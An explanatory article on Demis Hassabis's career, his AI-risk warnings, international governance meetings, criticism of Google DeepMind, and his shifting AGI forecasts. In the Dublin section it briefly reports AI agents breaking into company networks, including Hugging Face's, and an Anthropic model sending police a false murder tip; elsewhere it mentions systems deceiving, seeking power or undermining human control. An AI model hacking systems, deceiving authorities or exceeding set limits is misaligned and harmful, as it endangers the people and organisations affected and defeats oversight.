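# Demis Hassabis on AGI: risk, timelines and international governance

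## Who is Demis Hassabis, and which meetings and statements on AI risk has he joined?

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher and entrepreneur. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026, for most of that time as part of Google. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind aimed from the beginning to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Hassabis has said that AGI could do enormous good but could also go badly wrong. He has forecast when it will arrive and proposed institutions to govern it. He did most of this while deciding what one of the leading AI laboratories would build. That role gives his statements unusual weight, and it is also the main basis for criticism of him.

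Laboratories define AGI in different ways. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation with his Google colleague Manyika, Hassabis defines it as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He uses the human mind as the standard because the brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. The definition requires all of these capabilities, so a system that outdid people at most office work but could not come up with a worthwhile scientific conjecture would fall short.

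### From DeepMind to Alphabet

Hassabis came to AI research through games and neuroscience. According to the participant biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), he was a child chess prodigy who coded the best-selling simulation game *Theme Park* at 17. He then earned a computer science degree at Cambridge, founded a video game studio, and returned to university for a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, studying the link between memory and imagination.

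He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, who had worked on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and Mustafa Suleyman. In a Stanford talk whose transcript McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled that the business plan had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. The plan confused investors, but he says the founders meant it literally. "Solve intelligence" meant building AGI and, ideally, understanding the nature of intelligence along the way. By "everything else" he mainly meant science and medicine. AGI was therefore the goal before DeepMind had anything to sell, and years before Hassabis signed a warning about it.

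The company began with games because they offer clear goals and unlimited practice. Its first major system learned Atari games from only the pixels on the screen. It combined deep learning, which finds patterns in raw input, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that for months the system could not win a single point at Pong, and the company's couple of million dollars was running out. The same combination led to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis then turned immediately to AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and DeepMind used it to publish free predictions for about 200 million proteins. For this work, Hassabis and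 his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

By then DeepMind had belonged to Google for a decade. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $650 million (eNCA, *Google-parent Alphabet shakes up AI division*, 2026). Hassabis had turned down a higher offer from Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026).

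When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, journalists reported that DeepMind had pressed Google to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of its technology. Later accounts add that the deal barred military use. These terms are known only from such reports. The companies did not publish the contract, and Google did not disclose who sat on the board, so outsiders cannot check what the board could forbid or whether it ever forbade anything. If the reports are right, Hassabis was already asking for some kind of oversight in 2014, through a private agreement between a company and its buyer, with no government involved.

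In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, and made Hassabis chief executive. The merger put him in charge of Gemini, Google's main family of commercial AI models, just as public argument about AI risk was growing rapidly.

He gave up that job on 5 August 2026, when Alphabet announced that he would become its chief scientist and chair of Google DeepMind while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over research and model development. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close at hand and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" (ANI, 2026, *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role*). In a social media post that eNCA quoted, he also mentioned long-term strategy and his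 work at Isomorphic on curing disease.

Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the move came when the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late and Google had lost several senior researchers, including Jumper, who went to the rival laboratory Anthropic. Nolan did not report that any of this caused the move, and the stated reason may well be the true one. Whatever the cause, the move changes how to read Hassabis's warnings. Until August 2026 he ran the laboratory day to day. As chair he still has influence, but another executive now decides what Google DeepMind trains and releases.

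### Puerto Rico, January 2015

A year after the sale to Google, Hassabis helped to organise a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The organiser's own page, the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), gives the purpose as finding research directions that would maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman held three of the eleven seats on the scientific organising committee. The participants came from several camps that did not often meet:

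- AI researchers from universities and companies, among them Stuart Russell, Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever
- writers on the long-term dangers of AI, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- economists and lawyers, including Google's general counsel, Kent Walker
- Elon Musk, and Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype, who helped to fund the event

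Hassabis appears in the group photograph and in the programme. He spoke on the Sunday morning, in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. The organisers asked speakers in that session to leave questions about machine goals and ethics for the afternoon, when Bostrom, Musk and others discussed whether an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid runaway in machine ability) was science or fiction. Legg represented DeepMind on that panel. The programme therefore shows that Hassabis was an organiser of a safety conference and a speaker there on the route to AGI, but not that he spoke about its dangers. His remarks are not on record. The institute kept the press out, required permission before anyone shared a talk, and posted slides from the two other speakers in his session but none from him.

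The open letter that followed is better documented. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported on 11 January, in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), that over 70 researchers had signed, including all three DeepMind founders. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, also lists Hassabis among the prominent signatories on its page, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), where the count later passed 11,000. The signatories called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The attached list of research topics ranged from economics and law to computer security.

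The text does not mention extinction or call for slowing down or regulating anything, so a researcher who thought the long-term danger remote could sign it comfortably. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later one of Hassabis's sharpest opponents on this subject, signed it.

*AI Magazine* printed the letter at the end of 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), which lists Hassabis sixth among its ten authors. The byline is weak evidence that he drafted any of it, because the ten names are the first ten signatories on the institute's page, in the same order.

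He returned for the institute's follow-up conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The programme from the Future of Life Institute (2017) lists him as a speaker and panellist, again in a session on human-level AI, but this session also covered how to make systems more robust. This time the institute posted a video of his talk.

### The extinction statement, May 2023

Eight years after the Puerto Rico letter, Hassabis signed a much stronger, one-sentence statement, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its signatories hold that the world should treat reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war.

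Hassabis is the third signatory listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as CEO of Google DeepMind. The heads of two other leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed. So did Legg, and Suleyman, who had left to run Inflection AI. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center said it had verified signatures by email or personal contact, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. More than 350 people had signed at publication, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

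Signing this sentence meant accepting only that AI could cause human extinction and that the possibility deserves serious public effort. The sentence gives no probability or date and does not specify who should act or how. The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the sentence compares the two as priorities, and signing it did not mean agreeing that they are equally likely. Signing also did not oblige a laboratory to change course. htxt, a South African technology site, pointed out at the time that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not said they would stop developing their models.

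Some critics found that inconsistent. It would be if the sentence were a call to stop, but the organisers only wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared it.

Hassabis told Sebastian Mallaby, the author of a recent book on DeepMind, that he had thought long and hard before signing the statement and would have liked a second sentence about the benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the view that there was no risk. He said the chance of catastrophe was above zero, but nobody knew the percentage or the timescale. Two months earlier, he had refused to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He told Mallaby that a pause would achieve nothing unless the whole world, including China, joined it and someone could monitor it. In the spring of 2023, he seems to have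 been willing to endorse a public warning, but not a halt that only some developers observed.

He said a little more at London Tech Week in June, where he shared a platform with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The National (2023) reported that Hassabis argued for the precautionary principle because uncertainty was high and the impact could be huge either way, and that he called AI "far too big a technology for one country and one company". He also spoke about an AI safety summit that Britain planned for the autumn.

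### Bletchley Park, November 2023

That summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. The UK government held it to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Those attending included the US vice president, Kamala Harris, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. *Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists Hassabis among the industry leaders present, with Altman, Musk and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The official attendance list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Google DeepMind but covers only organisations, not individuals. A Getty photograph reprinted by Windows Central, with a caption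 dated 2 November, confirms that Hassabis attended.

On the first day of the summit, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to its main text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or failure to keep the systems in line with human intent. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop national policies based on those risks.

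The Bletchley Declaration sets no binding rules, creates no enforcement body and does not use the word "extinction". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, counted the summit a success in *On the UK Summit* because it had produced promises of two more, in South Korea and France. He noted that China had signed the declaration, but complained that the text neglected existential risk. Hassabis is not a signatory, because only governments were parties to the declaration.

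His company did take part in a smaller session on the second day, with ten countries, the European Union and nine other companies, but not China. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants acknowledged that developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and that governments should ensure outside evaluations take place, both before and after release. This was closer to the laboratories' daily work than anything in the declaration, though it too relied on stated intentions. Companies had also made a more concrete contribution beforehand. A minister told the UK Parliament that Google DeepMind and six others had published their safety policies at the British government's prompting.

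Hassabis's public contribution was a short endorsement of Britain's new AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing advanced models. It appears beside similar ones from Altman, Amodei and others in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. He began with AI's benefits, naming disease and climate change, then said that it would also bring new challenges and that governments, industry and civil society would have to develop "robust safety tests and evaluations" together. The remark is far blander than the sentence he had signed in May. A government press release is perhaps a poor place to look for candour, but the quotation does record his support for testing by a public body, which the May statement did not address.

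Hassabis was blunter outside the official sessions. The weekend before the summit, LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, had accused Hassabis, Altman and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". He alleged regulatory capture, meaning that the big laboratories were playing up existential danger to shape the rules in their favour. Hassabis denied this in a CNBC interview carried by NBC Chicago, and on the summit's first day he called the criticism preposterous, according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*.

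Hassabis's denial cannot settle what his motives were. It counts in his favour that he was helping to run a conference on avoiding the pitfalls of AI in January 2015, when there was little prospect of regulation for anyone to capture. But DeepMind did have the access that worried LeCun. The CNBC report noted that the company was closely informing the British government's approach before the summit.

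## What dangers does Hassabis see in AGI, and does his conduct match his warnings?

Hassabis gave one of his bluntest warnings before the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, in an interview that TIME published in January 2023. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, referring to an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release products first and fix problems later. He said AI was close to yielding tools that could deeply damage human civilisation. He compared many people in the field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material", and said everyone else was a guinea pig.

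TIME reported that Hassabis was urging his competitors to take more care, but the published quotations name none. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, since it let the public use its tools more readily than DeepMind did. He was probably not reacting to ChatGPT, because *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) dates the conversation to November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released the chatbot.

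Hassabis doubts that AI's errors will stay small enough for people to learn by trial and error. He told Perrigo that researchers must measure the risk and deal with it "ahead of time with as much foresight as possible", because waiting until afterwards could be extremely risky with a technology this powerful. He also pointed out that AI systems can spread around the world wherever people build them, so a mistake in one place could spread to others. He seems to have thought this way for a long time. Alan Eustace, who led Google's scouting trip to DeepMind in 2013, told TIME that Hassabis wanted to understand the consequences for society before anyone invented the technology.

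### Misuse and loss of control

Hassabis sorts the dangers of AI into two groups. The first is misuse by people. He calls AI a "dual purpose" technology, meaning a system that finds cures could find toxins if someone reversed its goal. TIME described such a case in 2023, in which researchers working on a drug-design system found that others could easily use it to make deadly chemicals. Hassabis told Perrigo that the hard part is giving scientists access to these systems while denying it to "would-be bad actors", ranging from lone individuals to rogue nations.

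Open models, which anyone can download and run, make that harder because the developer cannot take them back. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, an interview from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Hassabis called Google a "huge proponent" of open source and listed discoveries it had published. He then asked how to stop bad actors from repurposing such technology, but did not offer an answer.

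Hassabis considers some kinds of misuse closer than others. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that frontier models already posed challenges for cybersecurity and that nuclear and biological threats "may soon emerge".

The second danger is that people lose control of the technology itself. Hassabis expects AI to become more agentic, pursuing goals through many steps without a person directing each one. He told Bloomberg Television that more autonomous systems would have more potential for "doing things that maybe we didn't intend", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*. He told Perrigo that people would need to understand what such systems were doing and set limits that a highly capable, self-improving system could not change.

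In May 2026 Hassabis said that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He described the current stage as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers much more productive but the systems do not yet improve on their own. He expected the next stage to bring faster research and new risks. By his own account, therefore, his laboratory was working towards one of the things he warns about.

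Both dangers arise from the commercial incentive to build powerful agents. Hassabis said in Paris that companies will build them because agents are more useful, and that they will then be "even more powerful in the wrong hands". A laboratory cannot easily make agents more useful without also making them more dangerous.

Hassabis is much more concrete about misuse than about loss of control. When Perrigo asked him for the worst case, he said science fiction had covered it and went on to his two groups of risk. Perrigo pointed out that this was not a scenario and asked again, and Hassabis gave toxins, an example of misuse. He has signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, but in this interview he did not describe how a system that escaped control would do so.

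### The race

Hassabis thinks competition makes both dangers worse. In the May 2026 Stanford talk that McDowell published, he described a "double race", one among companies that feel they are in a life-or-death struggle and another between the United States and China.

He called the result a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Every laboratory would prefer that all of them took time to test their models, but one that delays alone loses ground, so each has a reason to release early. Hassabis said that laboratory leaders talk to one another about safety and that none of them wants a catastrophe. In his account, good intentions are not enough, because a laboratory that releases early while the others wait gains an advantage.

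Hassabis has even welcomed obstacles to his own industry. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he discussed how shortages of memory chips and a retreat from open research were holding AI back. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," he said, because there was little time to settle other questions before AGI.

Some of those questions would remain even if the technology were safe. Hassabis often says that AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and he complains that economists do not take this seriously. When Perrigo asked how the wealth would reach people who do not control it, Hassabis said he had not spent much time on that, "although probably I increasingly should". He suggested that cheap energy and resources would end much of the scarcity behind inequality, but Perrigo replied that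 somebody would still own the asteroid mines.

### From the Nobel Prize to Dublin

Hassabis's warnings became more urgent after the Nobel Prize, though not immediately. A month after the prize was announced, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) published *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, which was mainly about scientific discovery. They discussed the dangers near the end, and believed that "with enough time and care, human ingenuity will solve them". Their slogan was that the field had to be "both bold and responsible".

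Three months later in Paris, Hassabis was less cheerful. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué. He told Axios that rules for AI had to be international, but that the world seemed to find this very difficult, and he gave climate as an example.

He has been reluctant to say how likely a catastrophe is. In April 2025, Perrigo asked him whether AI systems would seek power and deceive people by default, or whether this was only a remote possibility. Hassabis replied that eminent researchers stood on both sides, which he took as a sign that nobody knew enough to quantify the risk. He said some evidence suggested that control might be easier than the worst pessimists had feared, but that the risk was still "significant". This is close to what he told Mallaby about 2023, when he would say only that the chance was above zero.

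Uncertainty alone does not explain his reluctance, because he gives odds on other uncertain things. At Davos in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*. His refusal may well be honest, since there is no track record from which to calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe. But without a number, readers have to judge from his tone and proposals whether he has become more worried.

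His tone changed in 2026. In February, at a summit in Delhi, he told the BBC that research into the threats needed "to be done urgently" and that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks", according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). In May he told Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of a new era that AGI would bring. He admitted to Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative", chosen partly to create urgency among governments, economists and the public. That is a reason not to read too much into a single striking phrase, though it doesn't make his warnings insincere.

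A few days later at Stanford, Hassabis called AI a "species-level transition" and said humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). Neither phrase is in the lightly edited transcript that McDowell published. The student newspaper also reports a challenge to supporters of open-source AI that the transcript lacks. The quotations may be accurate, but the newspaper is the only source for them.

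The transcript supports a milder version. Hassabis says in it that the public is right to be concerned, that society does not have long to prepare, and that the next few years will be critical. He calls himself "a cautious optimist".

In July 2026, Hassabis warned that open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous cyber capabilities, and far graver biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months, according to Axios's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. That period ends around January 2028, so it is too early to tell whether he was right. The wording is Axios's paraphrase, and his essay of the same day gives no deadline.

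A warning about open models also suits Google, which sells access to closed ones. But Hassabis stressed in the same interview that the major laboratories' own future models would be dangerous too, which makes his warning look somewhat less self-interested.

Hassabis used the phrase "warning shot" for different things during the year. In May he meant Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities had caught governments and businesses unprepared. In July he meant cyber risks from AI in general. By the time he spoke at a summit in Dublin on 14 October, AI agents had themselves broken into company networks, including that of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had sent police a false tip about a murder. These were examples of his second danger, because the systems had exceeded the limits people had set for them.

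*Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (Shahid, 2026) reports that Hassabis called the hacking incidents "early warning shots". He said they had not been very serious because the AI systems were not yet very powerful. He warned that incidents could become major within the next year or two unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems. He suggested borrowing ideas from biology and the nuclear sector, which have long experience of protecting dangerous materials.

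He also said the world would eventually need an international body. But he had not signed a letter from more than 400 scientists calling for similar restrictions, according to InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Reuters. The report does not give his reason.

### Between the sceptics and the opponents of AGI

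Hassabis argues that when experts disagree and the stakes are this high, it is sensible to prepare for the possibility that AI will go badly, though he does not claim to know that it will. His disagreement with people such as LeCun, who think talk of catastrophe is overblown, is mainly about how to respond to that uncertainty.

He also disagrees with those who think nobody should build AGI. According to Digital Watch, he and Amodei rejected extreme "doomer" scenarios at Davos but accepted that increasingly autonomous systems carried real risks. He is going ahead mainly because he thinks the world needs the technology, which he has compared to the cavalry. He told Perrigo that without AI on the way he would be "very worried about society today", because he doubts that countries will act together in time on problems such as climate change.

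Hassabis would postpone one kind of system, machines that at least seem conscious. He told the Stanford audience that laboratories should first build AI as a tool and use it to study consciousness, and that society could decide later whether to make such machines.

In the July essay, Hassabis was confident that people could solve the technical problems, but only on the condition that they gave themselves enough time, and he added that "we aren't doing that". His faith in human ingenuity also fits poorly with his first warning, because people have solved many hard problems by trial and error, a method he thinks is too dangerous for AGI. An opponent of AGI could accept nearly everything he says about the risks and conclude that laboratories should stop until his condition is met.

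### Does he help to run the race he warns about?

The main criticism of Hassabis is that he warns about a race while running one of the leading teams. TIME raised it in the same article that carried his "move fast" warning. In early 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla research, which showed that developers were training many leading models inefficiently and explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis said an internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be wrong, since less scrupulous firms might use it to release more powerful models without safeguards. DeepMind published anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know".

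That is a fair reason to publish one paper. But if every laboratory reasons this way every time, none will hold back, which is the dynamic Hassabis complains about.

There is also evidence that he tried to limit what Google could do. He told TIME that Google had been "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines when it bought the company. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would prevent any single company from controlling its AI. Alphabet ended those talks in 2021, and Hassabis did not deny they took place. When TIME asked whether the ethics board from the 2014 sale existed, he said it was "all confidential".

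#### The weapons pledge

Google's 2018 AI principles listed things the company would not do. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list covered weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google dropped the list on 4 February 2025.

Hassabis and Manyika defended the new principles in *Responsible AI*, a post on Google's blog. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should win that competition and that companies should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". They said Google would stay consistent with international law and human rights, and would assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. The post does not mention weapons, so readers who did not know the old list would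 not learn that Google had removed its ban on them.

Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) criticised Google for replacing explicit prohibitions with a promise to "align with" human rights, without explaining how. It conceded that it was unclear how closely Google had followed the old rules, but said that employees could at least cite them. DeepMind staff had done so the year before in a letter urging the company to end its ties with military organisations, according to Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*.

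Perrigo told Hassabis that DeepMind's sale contract had ruled out military use, and that Google now sold DeepMind's technology to militaries including those of the United States and Israel. He asked whether Hassabis had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis answered, without disputing the description of the contract. He said that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that open models had made capable AI available to everyone. He said DeepMind planned to focus its custom work on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he felt "a moral duty" to help.

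Work on cyber defence and biosecurity fits his warnings about misuse, but his claim to Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles" is hard to accept. Google kept its commitment to weigh benefits against harms but dropped the ban. A ban rules out a weapon however large its expected benefits, whereas a weighing test lets the company decide each case for itself. The principles applied to all of Google, so the decision was probably not his alone, but he put his name to the defence of it.

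#### The late safety report

The second case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in late March 2025 and described as its most capable model yet. It came without a model card, the document in which a developer reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported that this broke a promise Google had made at the White House in July 2023 to publish such reports for major new models. At a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google had also joined an international pledge to report publicly on models' capabilities and risks, and on whether outside organisations had taken part in testing.

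On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to Hassabis from 60 British parliamentarians, who accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported the complaint, and TIME quoted their warning that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". One signatory, the former defence secretary Des Browne, made an argument much like Hassabis's own. He wrote on the page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) that if companies treat such commitments as optional, the result could be "a dangerous race" to deploy powerful AI without safeguards.

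Google DeepMind denied that it had broken its promise. Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, a digest of Fortune's coverage, reports that the company published a simplified six-page card three weeks after the release and said a more detailed technical report would follow. People were therefore using the model for three weeks before the company published even a basic account of its tests, though the delay does not show that it skipped them.

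Google DeepMind has also done work that matches his warnings. The blog post that defended the new principles announced an update to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for dealing with severe risks from its most powerful models. The update added stronger recommendations for preventing model theft and a section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control, the second of Hassabis's two dangers. This is the company's own description of its rules, so it is better evidence of what Google DeepMind intends than of how well the rules work.

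Hassabis's broader defence is that one laboratory cannot end the race. At Stanford he said he had worried about a race 10 or 15 years earlier and would have preferred a slower scientific effort, but that Google DeepMind was "only one actor" and some government involvement was needed. This position is consistent for someone in a prisoners' dilemma, because a rule that binds everyone removes the penalty for being careful. It could explain why Google DeepMind would not hold back a finished model for six months while its rivals released theirs. It is a much weaker excuse for the missing model card, which the company could have prepared during testing.

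## When does Hassabis expect AGI, and how has his forecast changed?

Hassabis's forecasts for AGI depend on his definition of it, which covers every human cognitive ability. In a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026, published as IISc's *Fireside Chat*, he said this definition sets a "quite high bar" and had never changed in the 20 to 30 years he had worked on the subject. He has also warned against using AGI as a marketing term, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

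Hassabis often complains that current systems are inconsistent. They win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but "sometimes still make mistakes on elementary maths", as Mathrubhumi quoted him in February 2026. He calls this jagged intelligence and says a truly general system would not have it. He also said current systems could plan over short periods but not long ones.

Memory and continual learning are missing too. Continual learning means a system keeps learning from experience after its developer has finished training it. Hassabis says today's AI has a "goldfish brain" because it can look something up on the internet, but what it finds does not change the model. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". At Davos in January 2026, he added working robots to the requirements for AGI, according to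 the World Economic Forum's transcript.

The hardest requirement is scientific creativity. Hassabis thinks finding a question or theory worth pursuing is much harder than solving a problem somebody has already posed. His "Einstein test" is meant to detect the harder ability. Developers would train a system only on knowledge up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The IISc transcript includes the proposal but misprints 1915 as 1950.

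*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article about Hassabis's change of forecast, describes a harder version, in which the system's knowledge stops before 1901 and it must reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. In the 1911 version, special relativity would already be in the training data.

Either version would be difficult to run fairly. Developers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data, and a system might fail only because too little text survives from before the cutoff. A system could also pass by discovering general relativity and still fail at elementary maths or robotics. By Hassabis's own definition, the test therefore covers only part of what AGI requires, although he called it "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system".

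Hassabis doubts that making existing systems larger will be enough to reach AGI. In December 2025 he estimated that AGI still needed one or two breakthroughs as important as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. He was less definite in April 2026, when he said he would back Google to make the breakthroughs "if there are any missing ones", according to the transcript Versolexis published.

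### The forecasts

Hassabis has long had a date of around 2030 in mind for AGI. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that DeepMind's founders had thought of AGI as a 20-year project when they started in 2010. At Google's I/O developer conference in May 2025, an interviewer asked him and Google co-founder Sergey Brin whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said just after.

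The evidence for his other forecasts varies in quality. The Davos and Stanford conversations have transcripts, and he wrote the July 2026 essay himself. *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) and *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (IANS, 2026) quote him directly. *"Transformative" AGI is on the horizon, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (Axios, 2025) confirms the date of the December interview, but the figures come from TeamDay's summary.

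The April forecast comes from a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Two of the summer forecasts come from the newsletter The AI Corner, the first of them from *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports the October forecast, which appeared in a Wall Street Journal profile.

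The last column of the table counts forward from the month he spoke. Words in quotation marks are his, and the rest is paraphrase.

| When | Where | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind's founding, as he recalled it in 2024 | A 20-year project | About 2030 |
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal festival (Bove) | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | By 2033 |
| January 2025 | Interview | "probably three to five years away" | 2028 to 2030 |
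| May 2025 | Google I/O, with Brin | Just after 2030 | 2031 or soon after |
| December 2025 | Axios summit, San Francisco (TeamDay) | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos (World Economic Forum) | "still on the same kind of timeline" (a 50% chance by the end of the decade); also "five to 10 years away" | Even odds by 2030; also 2031 to 2036 |
| February 2026 | AI summit, Delhi (IANS) | "on the horizon in five to eight years" | 2031 to 2034 |
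| April 2026 | Interview (澎湃新闻) | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Interview after Google I/O (Axios) | Four years, or even sooner | By 2030 |
| May 2026, published in June | Stanford (McDowell) | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| By July 2026 | Semafor interview (The AI Corner) | Two to five years | 2028 to 2031 |
| July 2026 | His essay (Hassabis) | "probably only a few short years away" | No date |
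| August 2026 | Statement on his change of office (*Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership*) | "close at hand" | No date |
| By August 2026 | Interview with the WCIT, a London guild of information technologists (The AI Corner) | "Around four or five years... so around 2030", at 50% odds | About 2030 or 2031 |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal profile (Kanchwala) | Two to three years: "I'm updating nearer and nearer" | 2028 or 2029 |

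The automatically generated Stanford transcript gives Hassabis's forecast as "20, 30 plus or minus a year". This means the year 2030 rather than 20 to 30 years, since he had just said that AGI was only a few years away. He was clearer with Fast Company Middle East, saying "2030 is when I expect it to arrive, either plus or minus a year".

### Did the central date move?

Until August 2026, Hassabis mainly changed the latest date in his forecast. In December 2025, he gave a range of five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. Five months later, at Stanford, he gave a range of 2029 to 2031.

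Hassabis's central estimate is harder to determine because his statements were inconsistent. The midpoints of his December and Stanford ranges are about 2033 and 2030, which suggests that he moved his forecast forward by about three years. But at Davos the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and he replied that he was on the same kind of timeline. The newsletter summary of the WCIT interview gives the same odds for 2030. By that measure, his central date did not change between early 2025 and August 2026.

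The two figures he gave at Davos contradict each other. If he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, he couldn't also have thought it was five to ten years away, which would make 2031 the earliest likely year. "Five to ten years" was probably a loose phrase, which he used to make the point that even his timeline left society little time to prepare. He gave the 50% figure when asked about the forecast itself, so 2030 is the better estimate of what he believed.

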